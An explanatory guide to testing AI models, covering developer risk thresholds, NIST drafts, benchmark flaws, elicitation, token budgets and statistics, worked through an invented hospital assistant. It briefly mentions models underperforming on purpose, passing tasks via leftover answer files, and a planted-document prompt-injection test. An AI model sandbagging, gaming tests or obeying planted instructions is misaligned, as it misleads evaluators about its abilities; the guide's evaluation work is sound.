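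A large jump in capability is another reason to test early and thoroughly, because the model may be able to do things that its predecessors couldn't. Developers can spot jumps by running quick benchmarks throughout training. They can also track the model's perplexity on scientific documents, which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. A sudden improvement or an unexpectedly low score calls for closer tests straight away. A low score may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. Developers with many research groups sometimes exempt training runs that use less than a set amount of computing power, but they make exceptions for specialised models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

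Early testing is less accurate because a half-trained model may fail tests that it would pass after fine-tuning. Tests during training therefore can't replace the tests just before release.

How deeply to test before release also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, so it may first release it to trusted partners with low usage limits while testing continues. A company that publishes the weights can't get them back, so it should finish testing first. Reversibility helps mainly with harms that build up gradually, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack that has already happened.

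### How developers word their thresholds

Developers use four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is set on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold, such as a maximum yearly probability of some disaster, addresses danger directly, but nobody can estimate the probability reliably. A capability threshold describes something the model can do, and an outcome threshold describes a scenario that the model would help bring about. The Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common in its members' cyber policies. It suggests using compute to decide which models to assess, then comparing those models with a reference model.

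By January 2026 the members had largely converged on two cyber dangers. A model might give people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, or it might carry out a whole attack by itself. The members' wordings still leave testers a lot to decide, as these examples show.

| Developer | Threshold in January 2026, shortened | What testers still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
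| Amazon | Material help, beyond other public resources, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | How much help is "material" |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How to convert a test score into expected harm |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | Which protections count as best practice |

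The Forum acknowledges most of these difficulties. It advises developers to combine several tests, because one result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The tests should show whether the model is significantly better than existing resources at tasks such as planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware or gaining wider access inside a network. But the Forum says it is still unclear which combination of results is enough. It also points out that the thresholds mostly concern unskilled attackers, although well-funded expert groups may be able to do the most harm.

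OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. In the January wording, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. It reaches Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened, critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

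OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet that level. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it and would need stronger safeguards. The announcement explained Critical as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That sounds a little easier to meet than "without human intervention", since a person could still help at some steps. A tester would need to know which meaning applied.

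The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. Anyone who relies on a developer's threshold should record the date of the version along with the result.

### What this kind of scoping leaves out

These thresholds concern disasters. The Forum's assessments typically cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. They sometimes also cover a model's ability to deceive. A model could stay below every threshold and still rank job applicants unfairly because of their ethnicity.

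Civil-society groups object that scoping of this kind neglects discrimination and people's rights, including in a coalition letter about NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST presents the draft as guidance on only one type of evaluation, which partly answers the objection. This limited purpose explains why the draft isn't a complete guide to testing, but it is a less convincing answer to the concern about rights, because organisations tend to measure whatever they have convenient instructions for measuring.

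NIST's other approach is to let each organisation choose. In its July 2025 outline for a proposed testing standard, NIST plans a general framework and does not expect to prescribe particular methods. It designed AI 200-2, its draft on tailored assessments, to start from the objectives of whoever runs the assessment. This allows tests for discrimination but doesn't ensure that anyone runs them, since the people a system treats unfairly are often not the ones who set the assessment's objectives.

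Developers have a reason to concentrate on disasters, which may be irreversible and which few others have the access to test for. Discrimination also depends heavily on how the deployer uses the model. But some discrimination comes from training, and the deployer can't retrain the model, so both the developer and the deployer need to test for it.

### What a deployer can test

A deployer can often only send text to a model and read the reply, so it can't measure the most that the model could do. It usually needs to know only what will happen in its own deployment. It can act on what it learns by changing the instructions, documents, access rules or permitted uses, or by deciding not to launch.

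Under NIST's draft AI 200-2, an organisation first works out what it needs to know, then chooses what to measure. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, lists the draft's four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. Marks stresses that the draft contains no standard set of tests that every system must pass.

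For the hospital, the first stage produces a one-page scope. All its figures and details are invented.

| Item | The hospital's scope |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the assistant to all 1,200 staff on 1 March, after a pilot with 60 |
| Claim | Staff get correct answers from current policies, and nobody sees a document they have no right to see |
| Intended uses | Questions about policies, leave, equipment and incident reporting |
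| Likely unintended uses | Interpreting test results; drafting notes about patients |
| Users | Nurses, doctors, porters, clerks and agency staff, some of whom share a login on ward computers |
| Data reached | 3,400 documents, including 300 superseded policies and a restricted personnel folder |
| Threat model | Mostly hurried staff making honest mistakes; sometimes a curious employee; rarely an outsider with a stolen password |
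| Boundary and version | The whole system, with the dates of the model, instructions, filter and document index |
| Time and budget | Three weeks and 25 working days of staff time |

No supplier could know about a detail like the shared logins. An access rule that depends on who is asking can't work properly if six people use the same account. The hospital may need to fix the shared logins before it tests anything.

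The second stage turns the scope into tests. In AI 200-2, "events" and "tools" produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hospital, an event could be an afternoon in which five clerks try to open the personnel folder through the assistant. To choose events, the hospital lists the worst outcomes and checks what the supplier's report already covers.

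| Worst outcome | What the supplier's report covers | What the hospital must test |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse follows a superseded insulin policy | Medical knowledge in general | Whether the search tool fetches the current policy and the answer matches it |
| A clerk reads a colleague's disciplinary record | Nothing relevant | The access rule, from every type of account and from shared logins |
| A patient's name appears in an answer | How the model handles personal data in general | The filter, including misspelt names and initials |
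| A doctor relies on the assistant's reading of a blood result | Scores on medical exam questions | Whether the assistant declines and directs the doctor to the laboratory |
| Hidden instructions in a document change the answers | Resistance to such tricks in the supplier's own tests | Whether a planted document has any effect |
| Staff who write less fluent English get worse answers | A general bias score | The same questions in several styles of English |

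The hospital can find suitable tests in Singapore's Starter Kit. The last row of the table is the hospital's own answer to the objection about rights. It takes little work, because the hospital can reword the 200 staff questions it already has.

The hospital then sets its thresholds according to how much harm a failure would do. It might accept 190 correct answers out of 200, provided none of the mistakes concerns medicines. For the personnel folder it should accept no failures, so a single disclosure stops the launch until somebody fixes the access rule. The clerks should try many times to get a disclosure, since a few attempts without one would prove little.

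The hospital leaves weapons and serious hacking out of its tests because the supplier has tested for both, and a staff assistant gives people little that they couldn't get from the supplier's public product. This holds only if the hospital's version keeps the supplier's safeguards, which the hospital should confirm in writing. The hospital also leaves out shift swaps and orders, because the first release can't do either.

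The last stage is to work out which conclusions the test results support. Marks suggests asking what the organisation was trying to learn, why it chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what it didn't test. Marks would ask the same questions about a supplier's report.

The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. If the hospital's IT department knows that it needs 190 out of 200, it could adjust the search tool within a week so that those particular questions work. To guard against this, the policy owners could keep 50 of the questions to themselves until the final test.

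## How is a capability assessment run?

Once an organisation has set the scope of an automated assessment, the remaining steps follow a fairly standard order. The testers define what they want to measure, choose a benchmark, decide how to put the questions to the model and look for the settings under which it performs best. They then try the setup on a few items, run the full test and read the model's answers. At that point they usually find mistakes and repeat some of the steps.

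NIST divides its draft AI 800-2 into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science follows the same order but stops before the third part, and gives outside testers more detail on elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft has four principles for designing a test: comparability between models, external validity (the test should resemble real use), cost control, and performance optimisation, NIST's name for elicitation.

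### Defining what to measure

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. The Network advises testers to define it precisely, state what it excludes, and measure its parts separately. To answer staff questions correctly, the hospital's assistant must at least find the right document, read it correctly, and admit when no document contains the answer. If one score covers all three abilities, the hospital can't tell whether to repair the search tool or change the model.

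A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report that score because they expect it to hold beyond those 500 questions, and validity depends on whether it does.

A benchmark score can be mistaken for a measure of a broader ability. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 faults that developers once fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each fault and the code as it stood before the repair, and a program then runs tests on the model's solution. A score of 60% means that the model's solutions passed the tests for 300 of these faults, which doesn't establish that it can fix 60% of software faults in general.

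METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, checked that reading. For its paper *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%, so METR scaled the models' results to that figure. Even then, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected repairs were merely untidy, while others broke different code or didn't fix the fault.

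The models were from 2024 and 2025, and they had one attempt each with no chance to respond to comments, which human developers normally get. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work. Its result does show that passing the project's tests is different from doing the maintainer's job, and that the benchmark measures only the first.

The Last Ones comes much closer to measuring what it is meant to measure. It is a simulated network for testing hacking ability, and a model scores by completing the 32 steps of an attack rather than by answering questions about attacks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The test directly measures whether a model can carry out a long attack on a network like this one. Because it covers only one network, a tester needs more evidence to make claims about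 others.

### Choosing a benchmark and knowing when to drop it

Testers usually start with public benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in free software such as Inspect and Moonshot. For each candidate, the Network recommends writing down what the benchmark claims to measure and how that relates to the objective, then reading some of the items. Testers should also check the difficulty, the number and variety of items, the cost, and whether published results are available for comparison. UK AISI relies more on open-ended questions than on multiple choice, partly because a model can find the right option by ruling out the wrong ones.

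Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, and contaminated when a model's training data included its questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified had both problems.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500. But in the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

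That figure applies only to the hard problems OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. If nobody could fairly solve those 82 and all the others were sound, no model could honestly score much above 84%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%.

Some scores were also unreliable because models had apparently seen the problems or their solutions before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. It is unclear how many points this added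 to any model's score, but OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, once described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, but its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

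A benchmark's reputation and an expert review are therefore not enough, and testers have to read the items themselves. Keeping test data secret helps limit contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, a new NIST programme tests models on data that developers can't see in advance. The hospital already has the same advantage because its 200 questions are about internal documents that are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

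### Deciding how to put the questions

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, including which items to use, how to word the prompts, which settings to choose and how to score the answers. UK AISI reports from joint exercises with other governments' institutes that minor changes in method can greatly affect the results.

Testers comparing models should always score them with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also use the same prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the hospital wants to know whether it can replace its model without changing the standing instructions, it should give both models those instructions word for word. If it is choosing a supplier and will rewrite the instructions anyway, it should adapt the prompt to each model, because a prompt that suits only one would be unfair to the other. It should also spend about the same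 time on each prompt, so that the more familiar model doesn't gain an advantage.

Testers also have to decide how many times to ask each question. Answers vary even with the model's randomness setting (its temperature) at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The Network treats repeated trials mainly as a way to reduce uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University argue convincingly that they should be a basic requirement. Two models can both score 70%, one by failing the same 30% of tasks every time and the other by failing different tasks on each run. A deployer can work around the first model's failures but can't predict the second's. In Princeton's tests of 14 models, reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

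### Drawing out what the model can do

A model's first score with a plain prompt is often well below what it can achieve. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

The easiest way to improve a model's performance is to write a better prompt. Testers remove ambiguities, state the format they expect, or tell the model to divide the task into steps. They can also raise the reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. More effort usually helps, especially in advanced mathematics, but costs more. Testers can then give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. A model with tools also needs a scaffold, software that passes the tools' results back to the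 model and lets it continue.

Allowing a model several attempts can greatly change its score. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. Testers call this measure pass@5. It is the right measure for a hacker, who can see which attempt worked, but it would be badly misleading for a nurse, who gets one answer about a dose and can't tell which of five would have been right.

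Further training is the most expensive option. A few hundred worked examples may teach a model the form of a task it can already partly do. A developer can also test a helpful-only version, which rarely refuses requests. Outside testers usually cannot do either unless the developer cooperates or has published the weights.

How much of this is enough depends on which user the testers have in mind. UK AISI considers an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A teenager with an ordinary account will try some clever prompts and give up. A criminal group might build a scaffold and spend thousands of dollars. A state that has stolen the weights can retrain the model, so a test without further training would understate that risk. The hospital's staff will type a question once and read the first reply, so its main test should use the real instructions, the usual settings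 and a single attempt. A more generous test would not measure the assistant as staff use it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains the same principle. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research organisation, summarises it as requiring elicitation to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. The institute compared what eight developers had reported for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described elicitation measures such as tools and repeated attempts. The institute found no mention of such measures from the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Those five may have taken them without publishing the details, but readers of their scores can't know how much effort went into elicitation.

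### Keeping some questions back

Elicitation can inflate a model's score, because testers who try many prompts tend to keep the one that did best on the questions they used. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the prompt. If a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, the best prompt will score about 73% on average by luck alone. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about 13 points, since the model would still average 60% on new questions.

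The Network considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the items into three groups with no overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which testers read closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they don't look at until they have made every choice, and which supplies the reported score.

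The percentages are only a starting point, since the number of items in each set matters more than its share of the total. For example, an assessment with 20,000 items does not need 15,000 of them for tuning.

The hospital has already arranged most of this. Its policy owners are holding back 50 of the 200 questions, which leaves five for exploration and 145 for tuning. Its threshold of 190 out of 200 is 95%, so passing requires at least 48 correct answers on the final 50. A set of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. Questions that are rewordings of each other should go into the same set. Otherwise the IT department will in effect have practised on the final test.

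### How much a bigger budget changes the result

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task. Several experiments in 2026 showed that this cap can substantially affect the results.

For UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests with unusually large budgets. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required a larger increase in the budget. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

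In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to other subjects. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and ran each task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they told it only that its answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a summary of its earlier work replaced the full text when that grew too long.

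| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from answering more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points | +17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
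| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. For the last column, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct answer during a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers added 25.2 points when the model was told which were wrong and 9.3 when it wasn't. Real users can seldom provide such reliable feedback.

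UK AISI gives a much larger figure for software, a gain of about 25% on the same two coding benchmarks. Most of the difference arises because UK AISI measured from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of the range testers already use. A tester would therefore miss a lot with a cap of 1 million tokens but very little with a cap of 16 million.

Newer models also benefit more from larger token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could do hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million, it could do tasks that take a person about four hours. These results cover models up to April 2026, so a small fixed budget probably understates the capabilities of current models by more. Most of this evidence comes from a single institute, but Irregular found a similar pattern in its separate hacking tests. For software,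 UK AISI itself notes that METR's results may not show the same pattern on every task.

Testers can set the budget by plotting the score against spending. METR (2026) suggests that the score alone is good enough if the curve is nearly flat, but that testers need to take spending into account if spending more still improves the result substantially. If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, testers should report the score as a minimum.

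Irregular proposes a further measure, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, 20 attempts at $2 each produce one success, so the cost per success is $40. At $10 each, 20 attempts produce eight successes, at $25 per success. At $30 each, they produce nine, at about $67 per success. UK AISI recommends looking for the budget where this cost is lowest. That budget is a good guide to what an attacker would find worthwhile, but a tester who wants the upper limit of the model's ability should keep raising it, because higher spending can still produce more successes, as it does at $30 in the example.

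### Checking the grader

A program can check whether code runs or a number is right. For free-text answers, testers often have another model grade them against a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain. The Network advises comparing the grading model's marks with human judgements on a representative sample before relying on that model.

A high agreement rate doesn't show that a grader catches mistakes. Suppose the hospital's policy owners mark 60 answers and find 54 right and six wrong. A grader that passes everything would agree with them 90% of the time but miss all six wrong answers. The hospital should count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately, and add some answers it knows are wrong so that there are enough wrong answers to test the grader. It should also check whether the grader favours long or confident answers.

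The human marks can then correct the grader's overall pass rate. If the grader passes 92% of 1,000 answers, but its pass rate on the sample is four percentage points higher than the policy owners', 88% is a better estimate. Prediction-powered inference is a more refined version of this correction.

### Running the test and finding its faults

The Network recommends starting with small runs on a few items to check that the software works and the results look plausible, then moving to larger runs, and running the complete test only once the testers trust the set-up. Testers should save everything the model received and wrote, because they can't tell from an average score why the model failed.

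A model often fails a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. Reviewers found refusals, faulty tools and other problems. The most common faults are fairly easy to find by checking the transcripts.

| Fault | How it appears | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Low scores on sensitive topics | Search for phrases such as "I can't help with"; count refusals separately from wrong answers |
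| Formatting error | The model writes "the answer is B" and the grader accepts only "B" | Read the answers marked wrong; state the format or make the grader more flexible |
| Broken tool | The same command fails again and again | Repair the tool and repeat the affected runs |
| Exhausted budget | The work stops in the middle | Count the runs that reached the limit; raise it |
| Degraded copy | Every score is a little low | Compare with the developer's published scores; try another provider |

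A degraded copy of the model is the hardest problem to notice, because it still works, only less well. The company serving the model may have stored the model's weights less precisely to save money (quantisation), reduced how much text it can read at once, or set up the wrong message format. The Network suggests using the exploratory set to check that results are close to published ones. That set seems too small, since five questions aren't enough to distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 70%. A few hundred items from a public benchmark with known results would be a better check.

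METR (2024) separates spurious failures, such as a crash in the test software, from real ones, such as a model that gives up too early. Testers may repair spurious failures at any time, even during the final test. They should try to overcome real failures on the tuning set, but any that remain in the final test count against the model. Testers should also review some of the passes, because a pass may be false, for example if the model found the answer in a leftover file instead of working it out. People naturally look for faults when a score disappoints them, and repairing only the failures can only raise the score.

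Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so NIST's evaluators use models with a rubric to search for suspicious transcripts. These models are also graders, so they need the same check against human judgement.

### Managing on a small budget

The Network doesn't say which steps a tester with little money should put first, or whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A tester can usefully decide by asking what kind of error each omission would cause. Weak elicitation makes a capability score too low, which the tester can disclose by reporting the score as a lower bound, such as "at least 40%". Tuning on the reported questions, or trusting an unchecked grader, makes a score wrong with no sign to the reader.

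A small organisation can therefore do without further training, elaborate scaffolds, very large token budgets and a second grader for the results. It can use free software instead of writing its own, and test minor changes on a subset of the items. Frontier Model Forum describes large developers doing the same, and running the full benchmark only if the first results come close to a level of concern. An organisation that takes these shortcuts can't claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. At UK AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model, excluding salaries. An organisation that can't afford this should rely on someone else's tests.

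It still needs a written definition of what it is measuring, a set of questions that weren't used to tune the system, a human check of the grader, a record of the exact version and settings, and someone to read the failures. For the hospital, most of the cost is staff time. Of its 25 working days (an invented figure), it might spend eight writing and agreeing the 200 questions, two marking answers to check the grader, and three reading every wrong answer. Running all 200 questions five times would cost very little by comparison, and would show which questions about medicines the assistant gets right only some of the time.

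## How certain are the results?

A test score is an estimate. Another set of questions, or the same questions asked again, would have given a slightly different number. Suppose an early version of the hospital's assistant answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and the hospital used none of them for tuning. (All figures about the hospital are invented.) The score is 80%, but the hospital wants to know how often the assistant would be right across all the questions of this kind that staff might ask.

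### The margin around a score

The standard error is the amount by which a score would typically vary if the hospital kept drawing new sets of 200 questions from the same source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for answers that are simply right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. For the hospital, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), which is about 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. If the hospital repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

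Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The hospital plans to hold back only 50, which would widen the margin to about 11 points either way at a score of 80%.

A margin that wide affects the launch decision. The hospital's pass mark of 48 out of 50 is meant to ensure 95% accuracy, but an assistant with a true accuracy of 95% would pass only 54% of the time, and one at 90% would pass 11% of the time.

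The simple formula also fails for small tests and extreme scores. For 48 out of 50, it gives an interval from 90.6% to 101.4%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. For 50 out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the hospital could be certain that the assistant never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the simple "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

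Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is an older formula that stays reliable near 0% and 100%. The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every possible accuracy is equally likely. Each takes a few lines of code with free software. The Wilson interval for 48 out of 50 is about 87% to 99%, and the hospital should report that range alongside the 96%.

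### Comparing two systems

Suppose a rival system scores 84% on a separate set of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 3.8 points. The rival's lead of 4 points has a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +11.5, so the hospital can't tell which system is better.

It could have worked this out before testing. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of questions for each system is

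n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.04²

which comes to about 1,440. With 200 questions each, the hospital had only an 18% chance of detecting a real 4-point gap.

Giving both systems the same questions makes the comparison much more precise. With separate sets, one system may get more of the hard questions by chance. With shared questions, only those on which the systems differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, of 200 shared questions, both systems answer 158 correctly and both fail 30, while the first system alone answers 2 correctly and the rival alone answers 10. The scores are still 80% and 84%, but the interval for the rival's lead is now about 0.6 to 7.4 points, which excludes zero. At this level of agreement, about 290 shared questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size.

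The number of questions saved depends on how closely the systems agree. In Miller's example they agree less, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 shared questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. (The example gives the variance of the difference as 1/9, but its assumptions imply 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions.) If the hospital's supplier reports a 2-point improvement on a few hundred questions, the hospital shouldn't pay extra for it without seeing the confidence interval.

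### Questions that resemble one another

These formulas assume that each question provides separate information. That may not be true if the hospital's 200 questions cover 40 policies, with five questions on each. If the search tool fetches the wrong version of a policy, the assistant will probably get several of that policy's five questions wrong.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. With five questions per policy and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 unrelated ones. The margin of error grows from 5.5 to about 8 points.

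The effect can be large in real benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only about 10%, so testers need to calculate the effect for each benchmark.

The hospital would learn more from questions on another 20 policies than from more questions on the same 40. Likewise, rewording its 200 questions in four styles of English is a good way to compare the styles, but it doesn't produce 800 independent questions.

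### Average, best and every attempt

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The 64% figure matters for a hacker who can keep trying, but a nurse who asks once has only a 5% chance of success.

The calculation assumes that every task has the same 5% chance of success. If the model always succeeds on 5% of the tasks and never on the rest, 20 tries per task still give a score of 5%. Testers therefore can't derive the best-of-20 score from the average and have to run the repeated tries.

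Organisations can report both pass@k, the share of tasks a model completes at least once in k tries, and pass^k, the share it completes every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including internal IT and HR requests. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of tasks on an average try, 89.4% at least once and only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had a smaller drop, from 66.5% on an average try to 47.5% all 20 times.

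The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 29% and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 28%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the tasks on all eight runs, while Kimi K3 passed no task on all eight. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once and a Claude Opus model completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, and Gemini completed none that consistently. On this evidence, a hospital choosing an agent to edit its rota should prefer Opus because it is more consistent, although 25 tasks is a very small sample.

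Comparisons are misleading when the two methods get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and the other only one try. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

Average scores also vary from run to run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in 12 configurations, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, though nothing had changed between them. A tester who ran two agents once each could easily mistake such a difference for a real improvement.

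Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation between runs, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. It is better to average several runs at the settings users will have.

### What it means to find no failures

Suppose the hospital makes 300 attempts to open the restricted personnel folder through the assistant, and none succeeds. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of 300 clean attempts would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, known as the rule of three.

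A rate just under 1% could still be far too high. If staff ask 2,000 questions a year that touch on personnel matters, that rate would mean up to 20 disclosures. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, it takes 2,995 clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, and 29,956 to rule out one in 10,000.

The calculation also requires independent trials that represent what will happen in use. Adversarial tests are neither independent nor random, because the clerks testing the folder choose their questions and base each attempt on what they learned from the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many questions it includes. If five clerks each spend an afternoon on it separately, the hospital has five trials. If none of the five succeeds, the true success rate could still be as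 high as 45% per campaign. That figure applies only to people with about the same skill and time as these clerks.

A clean result from a good team can still be strong evidence. Kaur argues that its value depends on how much more often the team breaks a faulty system than an acceptable one. If the team breaks 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a faulty one. If it breaks 90% and 85%, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. The hospital could estimate the rate for faulty systems by giving the clerks a copy with a deliberately broken access rule and seeing how many find the fault. Kaur observes that AI laboratories often have suitable models for such a check but almost never report the result.

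For very rare failures, no practical number of trials is enough. The hospital would learn more about the personnel folder by having a second engineer read the access rule's code than by making another 300 attempts.

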